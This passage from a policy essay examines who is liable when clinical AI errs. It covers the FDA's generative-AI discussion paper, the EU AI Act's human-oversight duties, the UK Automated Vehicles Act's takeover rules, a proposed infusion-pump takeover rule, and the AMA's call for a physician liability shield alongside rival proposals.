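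If the maker of the planning tool disclosed all of this, a neural network could pass. The FDA asks for a summary of the general method, and gives AI techniques as an example, but does not require anyone to be able to follow the calculation. The doctor might learn that the maker trained the tool on 50,000 patients, of whom 400 were on dialysis, and that kidney function had the most influence on today's estimate of 30%. That would let her review the basis in the FDA's sense, and she would know to trust the tool less for her dialysis patients, but she still could not tell whether the right figure for this patient was 15% or 60%.

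### The consultation on generative AI

Generative AI makes this kind of review harder because the same program can answer many different questions and may word its answer differently each time. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not even draft guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper also leaves open which functions count as devices.

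The paper suggests rating each function on two scales. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four steps on the first scale: information that does not direct anyone to act, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and full autonomy. The second scale rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) relays an example in which software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a clinician ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive.

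Supervised action ranks as less risky than autonomous action because, as Lenz explains, less oversight makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm. But a supervisor who cannot check the output, such as a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs, does not reduce that risk. The discussion paper covers part of this problem. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it raises questions about functions that generalists use instead of specialists, and about whether AI agents need extra safeguards when people have fewer opportunities to review what the agents do.

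The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a pre-sale study tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for testing less beforehand, because the first patients would bear the extra risk.

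The FDA asks how to divide the work of monitoring among makers, hospitals, clinicians and others. Makers and large hospitals can do this better than an individual clinician, who sees far fewer patients.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the consultation drew hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers argued that technology companies should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales, with some refinements, and calls for clinician oversight to be central to the design of the rules. The Chamber's members include device makers,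 so both sides have an interest in who has to check the devices.

### Who must make oversight possible in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. A system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisation using them. The Act calls this organisation the "deployer" and the maker the "provider". The table applies their main duties to the deterioration score.

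| Duty | Who has it | For the deterioration score |
|---|---|---|
| Enable the overseer to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Maker | Explain what a score of 82 means and for which patients it is less reliable |
| Enable her to remain aware of automation bias | Maker | Warn her that a low score may make her overlook signs of illness |
| Enable her to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely | Maker | Let her call a doctor at any score and turn off a faulty alarm |
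| Follow the instructions for use | Hospital | Use the score only on the wards and patients it is for |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Hospital | Train the nurses and let them call a doctor without permission |
| Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary | Hospital | Stop using the score if it repeatedly misses deteriorating patients |

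The hospital must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep any of the system's automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The logs could help a patient show what the software displayed and when.

The two articles require the maker and the hospital to equip an employed nurse or doctor to oversee the system, but neither makes her personally responsible for catching every error. But a doctor who runs her own practice is the deployer, so she has the duties in Article 26 herself.

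The maker can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. For example, it could instruct hospitals to have a nurse examine every patient within ten minutes of a score above 80. The hospital would have to follow that instruction even if the maker had never tried it on a busy ward. Article 26 requires the hospital to give the nurse "necessary support", which could reasonably include enough time, but it doesn't limit how many patients or alarms she can oversee.

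These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU amended the Act in a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. High-risk systems covered by product-safety laws, including the law on medical devices, must now comply from 2 August 2028, and stand-alone systems in other listed fields from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The 2028 date is a year later than the original Act required. It applies to medical software even if the software is not part of a machine, because the software is itself the regulated product. Devices on the market before their deadline are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

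In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform that would keep Articles 14 and 26 from applying directly to medical devices. It would leave the oversight requirements to later rules under medical-device law.

### Whether a right to review gives an ability to review

Regulators have good reasons to want a clinician involved. She can examine the patient and learn things that are not in the record. The American exemption also spares the FDA from reviewing every reminder about a vaccination or blood test, which a clinician can easily check. In Europe, Article 14 adds to other requirements, such as those on accuracy and training data, and is meant for the risks that remain, so a maker cannot defend a poor product simply by saying that a nurse was watching it.

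Permission to disagree is also not enough under either regime. The FDA denies the exemption when the clinician has too little time, and Article 26 requires overseers to have training and authority. The critics' complaint applies better to the evidence that regulators accept. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Article 14 requires the maker to enable oversight but does not specify what proportion of errors an overseer should be able to catch.

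More disclosure may not close this gap. The FDA wants makers to give clinicians detailed information about the algorithm, the data and the studies without overloading them. Smith and colleagues doubted that this would remain possible as systems became more complex. Telling clinicians about automation bias is unlikely to be enough either, since trained physicians still followed wrong advice in experiments.

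A right to review lets a clinician correct a machine when she has another way to reach the answer. The doctor who receives the interaction alert can check the labelling, and a radiologist can check the scan. The nurse with the deterioration score can examine the patient, which will expose some wrong scores, but not a falsely reassuring score for a patient who still looks well. The doctor with the readmission estimate may have no better method than the software's, in which case she can reject the estimate but not correct it.

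Before selling a machine, its maker could test whether nurses can catch its errors. It could show them 200 past cases, including 20 with wrong scores, and measure how many of the 20 they corrected and how many of the other 180 they wrongly overrode. If they corrected two and wrongly overrode 30, the maker should not be able to count their oversight as a safeguard. The test would measure an ability that the rules now assume, though it would miss errors that nobody had yet discovered.

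### Who pays when the check fails

Neither the American nor the European rules settle when a clinician should be relieved of responsibility. The American test determines whether software is a device, while state law mostly determines who compensates a patient. Device status can also protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of approval. Most AI devices take a less demanding route, which usually leaves such claims open.

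The EU's AI Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for makers or deployers that breach duties like these. The fine does not compensate the patient, so a family seeking compensation would have to sue under national law or, for a defect in the software, under the revised product liability rules. If a hospital had one untrained nurse overseeing the machine's scores for 60 patients, the family could use that breach as evidence of negligence. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

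The American exemption may also help a maker in court. It requires the maker to intend that clinicians will not rely primarily on the software's recommendations. If a doctor follows one and harms a patient, the maker can point to that stated intention, much as HeartWise pointed to its licence. The patient's best answer would be that the software did not give the doctor enough information to review the recommendation. If so, the software should not have been exempt, and the maker's own description of it would be evidence against the maker.

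## British law on self-driving cars: relief from blame with a duty to take over

Medical regulation does not settle when a clinician should be relieved of responsibility, but British law does settle the similar question for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat does not have to watch the road while the car drives itself, and commits no offence if it drives badly, but she must take over when the car signals her to.

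### Who answers for what

The Act protects people only in cars that the government has authorised. An authorised car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it, or monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". The authorisation specifies which feature drives the car, where, and in what conditions. While that feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge".

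A user-in-charge does not commit an offence through the way the car drives, so she cannot be prosecuted if it speeds, jumps a red light or fails to signal. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping the car's driving safe and legal and may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a joint venture. If the car breaks a traffic rule, a regulator can fine the entity, order it to put things right or suspend the authorisation, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025).

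The user-in-charge is still responsible for things that don't depend on watching the road. She must be licensed, insured, sober and awake, and must make sure children wear seatbelts. She is also responsible for unpaid tolls, and for bad parking if she leaves the car. If she sets off with a load that any careful user would see was dangerous, and it falls off and kills someone, she can be sentenced to up to life imprisonment under the Act.

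This immunity covers criminal offences and penalty charges, not compensation. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, without anyone having to prove fault. The 2024 Act builds on that law and on *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission.

### The takeover demand

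Suppose a user-in-charge is watching a film on the car's built-in screen when the car detects flooding ahead that it cannot handle. The car issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a demand that the user take over.

Any legal user, including one with a disability, must be able to perceive the signal to take over. The Law Commissions recommended combining sight, sound and vibration, since about one person in six has impaired hearing. Any film the user is watching also switches off automatically.

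She then has a limited time to take control, during which the car must keep driving safely and legally. The Act requires only that this period be long enough for her to prepare and take over. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds, in which a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 310 metres. Nobody has established that ten seconds is enough. A research review for the government found no single accepted takeover time, and some people who responded to the Law Commissions doubted that a handover in a moving car could be safe without a much longer warning. The Department for Transport has since asked whether it should set a minimum.

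In that time she has to look up, work out what is happening on the road and take the controls. Once she does, she is an ordinary driver, but she has a defence if the car leaves her in a bad position. The Law Commissions give the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before the user takes over. She commits no offence if she then drives as well as anyone could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. The Commissions had first proposed to protect her only if such a driver "could not have avoided the offence". They widened the defence because people find it hard to refocus on driving after looking away.

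If the person in the driving seat does not respond to the car's demand to take over, the car alerts her again when the time runs out, and her immunity ends even if she has not touched the wheel. The car must still deal safely with the situation. The Law Commissions expected it at least to come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. On a motorway, she could then be guilty of stopping illegally. If the car can park itself legally at the roadside, she commits no offence. She keeps her immunity for any offence that results from the car failing to meet the safety requirements for an unanswered demand.

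In court, the user has to prove that she was in charge and that the time had not run out, so she may depend on the car's log for evidence. If she had a stroke during those ten seconds, she would have to rely on the general criminal law, and the Law Commissions consider its treatment of medical emergencies unsatisfactory.

### Why the user does not have to watch

The Law Commissions' main reason is the "problem of passivity". People find it harder to monitor a task than to do it, and once their attention has wandered they can do little about an imminent collision. The Commissions concluded that the law cannot allow someone to look away and then hold her accountable for what she fails to notice. It can still require her to respond to a signal, as people respond to a fire alarm without watching it.

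Some countries expect more of the user. Germany requires her to take over if "obvious circumstances" show that the car can no longer cope, and France requires her to respond to emergency vehicles. SAE International, an engineering association whose levels of automation are an industry standard, expects the user of some systems to deal with a burst tyre. The Law Commissions reply that even attentive drivers often mishandle a burst tyre, and that 612 people died in such incidents in the United States in 2019. They also warn that a list of exceptions may reflect what the car cannot do, rather than what an inattentive person can do, and so make the user a liability sink, blamed for the system's failures. The carmakers' trade association accepted the principle, although it leaves carmakers with more of the responsibility.

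The Commissions were also wary of relying on instructions to users. French law protects a driver only if she switched the system on in line with its terms of use. Manufacturers could respond by writing ever longer terms, such as a ban on use in heavy rain that leaves the driver to judge how heavy it is. The Commissions wanted systems that could not be switched on in rain they could not handle. Under the Act, a user who switches the system on in the wrong conditions keeps her immunity unless she knows that somebody has deliberately interfered with the equipment to make this possible. Makers of medical software could likewise prevent a program meant for adults from running when the patient is a child, which is a better safeguard than a warning in the manual.

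### A law not yet in use

No user-in-charge can claim this immunity yet. The sections on authorisation, takeover demands and immunity were not in force in the official text of the Act, updated to June 2026. The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the statement was still a draft in July, with a consultation open until September.

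The provisions already in force cover narrower matters, such as tampering with a car's software and permits for automated taxi and bus services. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its page on the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. The Act shows how a legislature can write relief from blame into law, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

### Cars that leave the driver liable

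A driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road and remains liable throughout. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, was investigating 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash (Fortune 2022, cited by Lawton and colleagues). A driver who gets control back that late can do almost nothing to avoid the crash. In an authorised British car, a demand to take over that came so late would not end the user's immunity.

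The drivers usually had more than a second to see the danger. In a later report from the same investigation, NHTSA estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 incidents. It was at least five seconds in 54% of them and less than two seconds in only 7%, so an attentive driver would often have had time to brake. But in 82% of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These figures leave out every crash that a driver prevented, so they don't measure how often supervision works. They do support the Law Commissions' point about passivity, because the drivers had a duty to watch the road, yet most did not brake in time.

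Drivers may also misunderstand which kind of car they have. From 7 January 2027, companies will not be allowed to market a car to British users as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. Tesla has already renamed its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), as "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where it is seeking approval, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026).

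### A takeover rule for an infusion pump

The argument from passivity applies more strongly to a machine that treats a patient continuously while the clinician does something else, since this is closer to a self-driving car, than to software that recommends a treatment. A doctor reading a recommendation to start insulin is already paying attention, and her difficulty is that she cannot tell whether the recommendation is right.

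Imagine a pump that controls the blood pressure of patients with sepsis. It takes readings from a sensor connected to a tube in the patient's artery, and adjusts the dose of noradrenaline to keep the mean pressure between 65 and 75 millimetres of mercury. It is a closed-loop system, meaning that its own measurements determine the next dose and nobody approves each change. A regulator has authorised it for adults in intensive care, at up to 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A takeover rule based on the Act might work as follows:

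1. The pump issues a takeover demand if it loses the pressure reading, if the pressure stays below 60 for two minutes, or if the patient needs more than the authorised dose. An alarm sounds at the bedside, and the nurse's pager vibrates and shows the reason.
2. The nurse has three minutes to take control. Before selling the pump, the maker must show that nurses on working wards can do this in time, including at night.
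3. Meanwhile, the pump holds its current dose and checks the pressure every minute with an arm cuff.
4. The nurse examines the patient, checks the tube and the cuff reading, and presses a button to take control. She then sets the dose within the doctor's prescription or calls the doctor.
5. If nobody takes control, the pump calls the emergency team. Until they arrive, it keeps the drug running and makes only small changes, based on the cuff.
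6. The maker answers for the dosing until the nurse takes control or the three minutes end. After that, the nurse answers for her own decisions, and for failing to respond if she was able to. If she was not able to because the hospital had given her too many patients, the hospital answers.

Suppose the tube comes loose at two in the morning. The nurse arrives two minutes later, finds a pressure of 52 and raises the dose. If the patient's kidneys fail because the pump had been giving too little for the previous hour, she is not to blame, just as the driver who takes over in a one-way street is not to blame. But if she instead silences the alarm and goes back to her paperwork, she is responsible for what happens after the three minutes are up.

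The last two steps differ from the rule for cars. A car can usually stop, but noradrenaline wears off within minutes, so a pump that stopped could kill the patient. A user-in-charge also has only one car to think about, whereas a nurse may be resuscitating someone else when the alarm sounds. Making her automatically responsible after three minutes would create the kind of liability sink the rule was meant to prevent.

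Three minutes is only an example. The right figure would depend on how quickly nurses respond and how long a patient can safely stay on an unadjusted dose. If nurses needed five minutes and the patient could safely wait only two, the pump should not run without someone at the bedside.

### Where the comparison fails

Under the Act, a user-in-charge does not have to respond to anything on the road without a takeover demand. That would be the wrong rule for the nurse. The pump's pressure sensor has to be level with the patient's heart, and if it slips 40 centimetres lower, it reads about 30 millimetres of mercury too high. A true pressure of 42 then appears as 72, which is within the target range, so the pump issues no demand. If the nurse notices that the patient is confused and his skin is cold and mottled, she has a duty to intervene because she has information that the pump lacks.

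She would notice this because examining the patient is part of her job, whereas the user-in-charge has no other reason to look at the road. The Law Commissions similarly say that a user should respond to a fire inside the car, because this is not part of driving. The pump rule therefore needs a clause requiring the nurse to act on anything she learns, or should learn, from ordinary patient care, even though she doesn't have to watch the pump. This makes her protection less certain than a driver's, because lawyers can argue afterwards about what ordinary care would have revealed.

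Patients also vary more than roads. A car can detect whether it is on a motorway and disable self-driving elsewhere, but the pump cannot detect from a pressure reading that a patient has a torn aorta and needs a lower target, or has had high blood pressure for years and may need a higher one. A clinician has to check for such conditions before switching the pump on, much as a user-in-charge has to check the load before setting off. A narrower authorisation would exclude some of these patients, but only if somebody had diagnosed them.

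A safety standard for the pump would also be harder to set, because intensive-care doctors do not broadly agree on how to treat sepsis. The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, who do broadly agree on what to do at a red light.

Even if a regulator could agree on a standard, it would need the power to make a device's maker answerable in the clinician's place. Medical regulators do not have that power, and permission to sell a device does not have that effect. Under the Act, a public register names the entity responsible for each authorised car, which must be of good repute and financially sound. Inspectors will investigate accidents to find the cause, not to assign blame. Smith and colleagues point out that professional regulation can weed out poor clinical practice, but that there is no comparable mechanism for software developers.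 Utah comes closer by relieving Doctronic's named prescribers, but only from professional discipline. A hospital could adopt the pump rule as policy and train every nurse to follow it, but the policy would not bind a court or the nurses' regulator.

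## The American Medical Association's call for a liability shield, and rival proposals

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026). British law offers similar protection to people in the driving seat of self-driving cars, but only when a named company is responsible for the driving.

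### What the association is asking for

The association had set out its reasoning in an issue brief on 29 October. According to Muoio's *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (2026), the brief builds on the association's recent guidance on how organisations should use and govern clinical AI. It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The association's argument applies the control condition to the whole profession. As Vaidya reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026), the association argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and harm to patients when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control.

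According to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026), the brief also targets indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover the other's losses. Suppose a patient wins $1 million from a maker because its software was defective. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the maker, the maker could make the hospital pay. A doctor who runs her own practice and signed the same contract could have to pay the $1 million herself.

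Under the November policy, an injured patient would claim against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly against a health system that required the tool, instead of suing the physician for malpractice. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, health system, insurer or technology vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

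The requested liability insurance would pay only what the maker owes, so the patient would get nothing from the policy if the law let the maker defeat the claim by pointing to the doctor's final decision. Disclosure helps doctors more directly. Bettelheim mentions AI that misjudges how urgent a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge, and a doctor can hardly have a duty to question a machine she has not heard of. The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* asks for clear disclosure to health professionals whenever AI plays a part in clinical care.

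*AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an earlier policy revision in which the association already sought to align liability and incentives where the use of AI is mandatory. In a later set of principles, the association asked that physicians' liability be limited and follow current legal approaches, according to Medical Economics. It goes further in the November policy by asking legislatures to change the law. The policy itself has no legal force. Malpractice is mostly a matter of state law, so the association may have to win its shield one state at a time unless Congress overrides the states.

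### Plausible advice from incomplete results

The association gives the example of an AI system that bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to verify the recommendation. Whether the example supports relieving the physician of responsibility depends on details the association leaves out.

Suppose the software recommends metformin, a common diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. Doctors measure kidney function as a filtration rate, and American labelling rules out metformin when the rate is below 30, because the drug can build up and contribute to a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The software is using a rate of 68 from two months ago, which makes metformin a reasonable choice, but by last week the patient's rate had fallen to 24. The doctor accepts the recommendation and the patient becomes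 seriously ill.

| Where the missing information was | Could the doctor reasonably have found it? | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| At another hospital, which does not share its results | No | Possibly nobody |
| In the clinic's record, but the software failed to load it | Yes, by looking at the latest kidney test | The doctor, along with whoever caused the loading failure |
| With the patient, who said he had just been in hospital with kidney trouble | Yes, by asking more or repeating the test | The doctor |

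In the first version, the doctor is not to blame, but the AI has little to do with it. A competent doctor working without software would have seen the same 68 and prescribed the same drug, so this doctor would have a good defence under ordinary negligence law. A special shield for AI would mainly spare her the lawsuit.

The case for a shield is stronger if the missing result matters only to the software's calculation. Suppose the software chooses between two drugs using 200 items from the record, including a blood test that doctors do not normally consult for this choice. The test result fails to load, so the software recommends the wrong drug. The doctor would have to compare all 200 items with the record to discover the problem, and even then she would not know that the missing result had changed the recommendation. But the maker could have programmed the software to withhold its advice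 when an important item was missing.

American courts may not be very receptive to either defence. *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* reports that they have rarely excused doctors whose patients received substandard care because an intake form was incomplete, the medical literature was wrong or a drug company had not given adequate warnings. Courts have also taken cases in which doctors blamed software for recommending the wrong drug or treatment. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, says in the article that she worries most about physicians. The courts' willingness to take these cases supports the association's view that existing law does not reliably keep doctors out of court, though taking a case does not mean finding the doctor liable.

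### What "used as intended" would have to mean

The association's condition corresponds to premise 4 of the argument for relief, that the doctor did not cause the problem by misusing the tool. It omits premise 3, that nothing else she had would have revealed the error. Read literally, the condition would protect too many doctors, because the doctor in the metformin case used the software as intended in every version, including the one in which she ignored what the patient told her.

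The shield could also protect too few doctors. The maker usually writes the instructions, and could require the doctor to verify every input and output before acting. A doctor who missed an error would then not have used the tool as intended, so the shield would not cover her when she needed it. The Law Commissions saw a similar danger in the French law on self-driving cars. A legislature could avoid both problems by protecting a doctor who had no reasonable way to discover the error, and by disregarding any instruction to verify what she cannot.

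This narrower shield would also answer the objection that doctors become careless when they cannot be sued. The threat of a lawsuit can make a doctor look at the latest kidney test, but it cannot help her find an error that no reasonable check would reveal, so relieving her of liability for that error should not make her less careful. A shield for every intended use would also relieve her of liability for failing to look at the test.

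Neither version clearly helps a doctor who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong, because her own decision, rather than the AI product, caused the harm. In an earlier brief for state lawmakers, the AMA recognised that physicians might face liability for not using AI as well as for using it. Mock jurors already tend to be harder on doctors who reject correct advice. If the law protected only doctors who follow the machine, those with reasonable doubts would have another reason to keep quiet.

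This incentive can also help patients. Law academics at Michigan and Harvard argue, according to MedTech Dive, that because the law protects physicians who provide standard care, it may encourage them to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Patients then miss out when the AI recommends something better. A shield would make it safer for physicians to follow unusual advice, which is good for patients when the advice is right and any errors are ones a doctor could not have recognised, but bad for them when she could have recognised the error.

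### Claiming the oversight and refusing the blame

Five months before it asked for the shield, the AMA adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", and said physician oversight was essential whenever AI is used in patient care. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* lists the conditions the AMA wants lawmakers to impose. For example, a tool must work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician, and must have auditable data on its safety and efficacy. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes a "human-in-the-loop" policy that ensures a physician makes the final decision. In November, the month it called for the shield, the AMA also adopted a policy that distinguishes the use of AI as a tool from the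 practice of medicine. According to its summary of that policy, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

Critics could fairly say that the association wants doctors to keep their authority, and the income it brings, while someone else pays for the mistakes. If a physician must approve every decision because her judgment protects patients, she should be held responsible when it doesn't. It is hard to see why the law should require her approval if her judgment could not have protected them.

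Speakers at the association's own events have not always distinguished authority from liability. One AMA panelist said that physicians who use AI should understand they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. The panelist also asked for mandatory transparency from developers, so that physicians would know what the tools can and cannot do.

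The best reply is that a person can be in charge of something without being to blame for every part of it. An airline captain has final authority over a flight and is responsible for taking off in a storm, but not for a crack inside an engine that no pilot's inspection could reveal, and the aircraft still needs a captain. Likewise, a doctor can be responsible for deciding whether metformin suits this patient, and the maker for the calculation behind the recommendation. The association has also asked for some of the measures that would make oversight more effective. Hearing Review's *AMA adopts new policy for transparency in AI tools for medical care* describes a policy that clinical AI tools must explain their outputs and that third parties must assess the explanations. In experiments, explanations did little to help doctors reject bad advice, so this policy may achieve less than the association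 hopes.

The reply successfully defends the shield, but it weakens the June policy. A captain's authority makes flying safer because she can see and avoid many dangers. A family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs adds no such protection by approving the result of an eye test. If the association says she should not be blamed for missing an error she had no means of finding, it cannot also present her approval as a safeguard against that error. It can consistently ask for physician oversight where physicians can recognise mistakes and for relief from liability where they cannot, but then it cannot oppose all autonomous systems on the ground that a physician's review protects the patient.

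### Hospitals, insurers and makers

The association's position is strongest on mandatory tools, because a doctor who has to use a product did not choose its risks. A hospital that requires a tool can also test it on its own patients, negotiate with the maker and switch it off. But a mandate can be hard to prove. A hospital might leave the decision to its doctors while sending each of them a monthly count of how often they overrode the software. The November policy refers to "required" use, and a legislature would have to decide whether that includes this kind of pressure.

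An insurer can impose a tool on doctors who do not work for it. The Kentucky Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), a resolution put to its delegates in August, deals with insurers that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. It would make the insurer and its software vendors share malpractice liability equally for any harm to the patient. The rule is simple but could be unfair. If the software correctly estimated that a patient had a 40% chance of needing surgery, and the insurer had chosen to refuse everyone below 50%, the vendor would still owe as much as the insurer.

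Hospitals accept less of this responsibility than the AMA would give them. According to Bettelheim, they generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" can be hard to identify. Doctors make the same argument about themselves, but it is weaker for a large hospital, which can compare outcomes across far more patients. Even a large hospital would need the maker's data to detect a rare fault that shows up only across many hospitals.

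AdvaMed, the makers' trade group, is resisting some of the extra monitoring. It wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Asking for less monitoring of a low-risk product is reasonable. But if the maker does not look for faults after the sale, and the hospital and the doctor say they cannot, some faults will continue to harm patients until somebody notices by chance.

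Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user seems misguided. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. This is compatible with Mello's concern about physicians, because a court can hold both a maker and a doctor liable for the same injury. A few makers, including the maker of the autonomous eye test, have accepted liability by contract, but others still use contracts to leave the final decision with the doctor.

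### Where the rival proposals would put the error

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). It holds that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and is accountable for harm. She should be able to explain why she followed the advice, and should document why if she departed from it. Following it without reasons of her own may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

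This is less harsh in practice than it sounds. In the first version of the metformin case, the doctor could explain that the patient had diabetes, his last kidney test was satisfactory and guidelines supported the drug, so a board would have little reason to discipline her. It is much harder on a doctor who uses a system because it finds patterns that doctors cannot see, since the only honest reason she can give is that the system is usually right. The guidance is advisory, and each state board decides how to apply it. It also concerns professional discipline, so a legislature could shield doctors from lawsuits without affecting it. Utah did the reverse for Doctronic's named prescribers, shielding them from discipline but not from lawsuits.

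The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers instead. It would give them immunity from civil claims over an AI product's errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish the model's design specification and a summary of how they built and tested it, tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses, and keep this information up to date. A developer that behaved recklessly would lose its immunity.

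The bill treats the professional as the person who can prevent the harm once she has the right information. That is sensible for a specific, known weakness, such as poor performance in patients on dialysis, since a doctor who knows about it can ignore the advice for those patients. But the bill does not help when nobody has discovered the weakness. The developer then has nothing to disclose and keeps its immunity, while the doctor can argue that any competent colleague would have done the same. If both defenses succeed, the patient bears the loss. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

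A staging system published in *Nature* in July 2026 would make responsibility depend on the size of the AI's role. The maker of a test that reaches its own diagnosis would bear more responsibility than the maker of software that only looks up a guideline. This avoids holding the same party responsible for every error, and it resembles Pasquale's distinction between software that assists professionals and software that replaces them. But the size of the role is only a rough guide to whether a clinician can detect an error. A radiologist can look at a brain scan and correct an AI system that read all of it, while a doctor may have no way to tell that a program with a much smaller role has supplied a wrong number to her calculation. The staging system is an academic proposal with no legal force.

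Other proposals would compensate patients without first deciding who was at fault. New Zealand already does this for injuries caused by medical treatment. A public fund pays for care and part of the patient's lost earnings, and in exchange the patient usually cannot sue for compensation. The scheme covers failures of equipment and tools used in treatment, so a patient injured by a drug that software wrongly recommended might qualify without proving that the doctor or the software's maker was negligent. She would still have to show that the treatment caused her injury and that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of the treatment. Regulators can still investigate the doctor.

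Such a fund may do little to improve the software if every maker pays the same levy. Suppose two makers each sell software that doctors use 100,000 times a year. One program injures two patients and the other injures ten, and each injury costs the fund $250,000. A shared levy would be $15 per use, and the maker of the more dangerous program would have less reason to fix it than if each maker paid for its own record, when the levies would be $5 and $25. Smith and Fotheringham's risk pool could charge makers by their records, but only if somebody established which program had caused each injury, which would bring back part of the dispute that the pool was meant to avoid. Nobody has yet put their proposal into practice for medical AI.

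| Proposal | Who bears an error that the clinician could not detect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMA's shield | The maker, or the organisation that required the tool | Lobbying policy |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | The physician, if she cannot justify her decision | Advisory guidance |
| RISE Act | Usually the patient | Bill, which lapses in January 2027 unless it passes |
| Staging system in *Nature* | Depends on the size of the AI's role | Academic proposal |
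| Pooled or no-fault compensation | Everyone who pays into the fund | In use for medical injuries in New Zealand, but only a proposal for AI risk pools |

### The injured patient

If both were adopted, the proposals from the AMA and Senator Lummis could leave injured patients without compensation. Each relies on the party it leaves liable to pay, but together they would stop a patient from suing either the doctor or the developer. She could still sue the hospital, but only if it had required the tool or made a mistake of its own.

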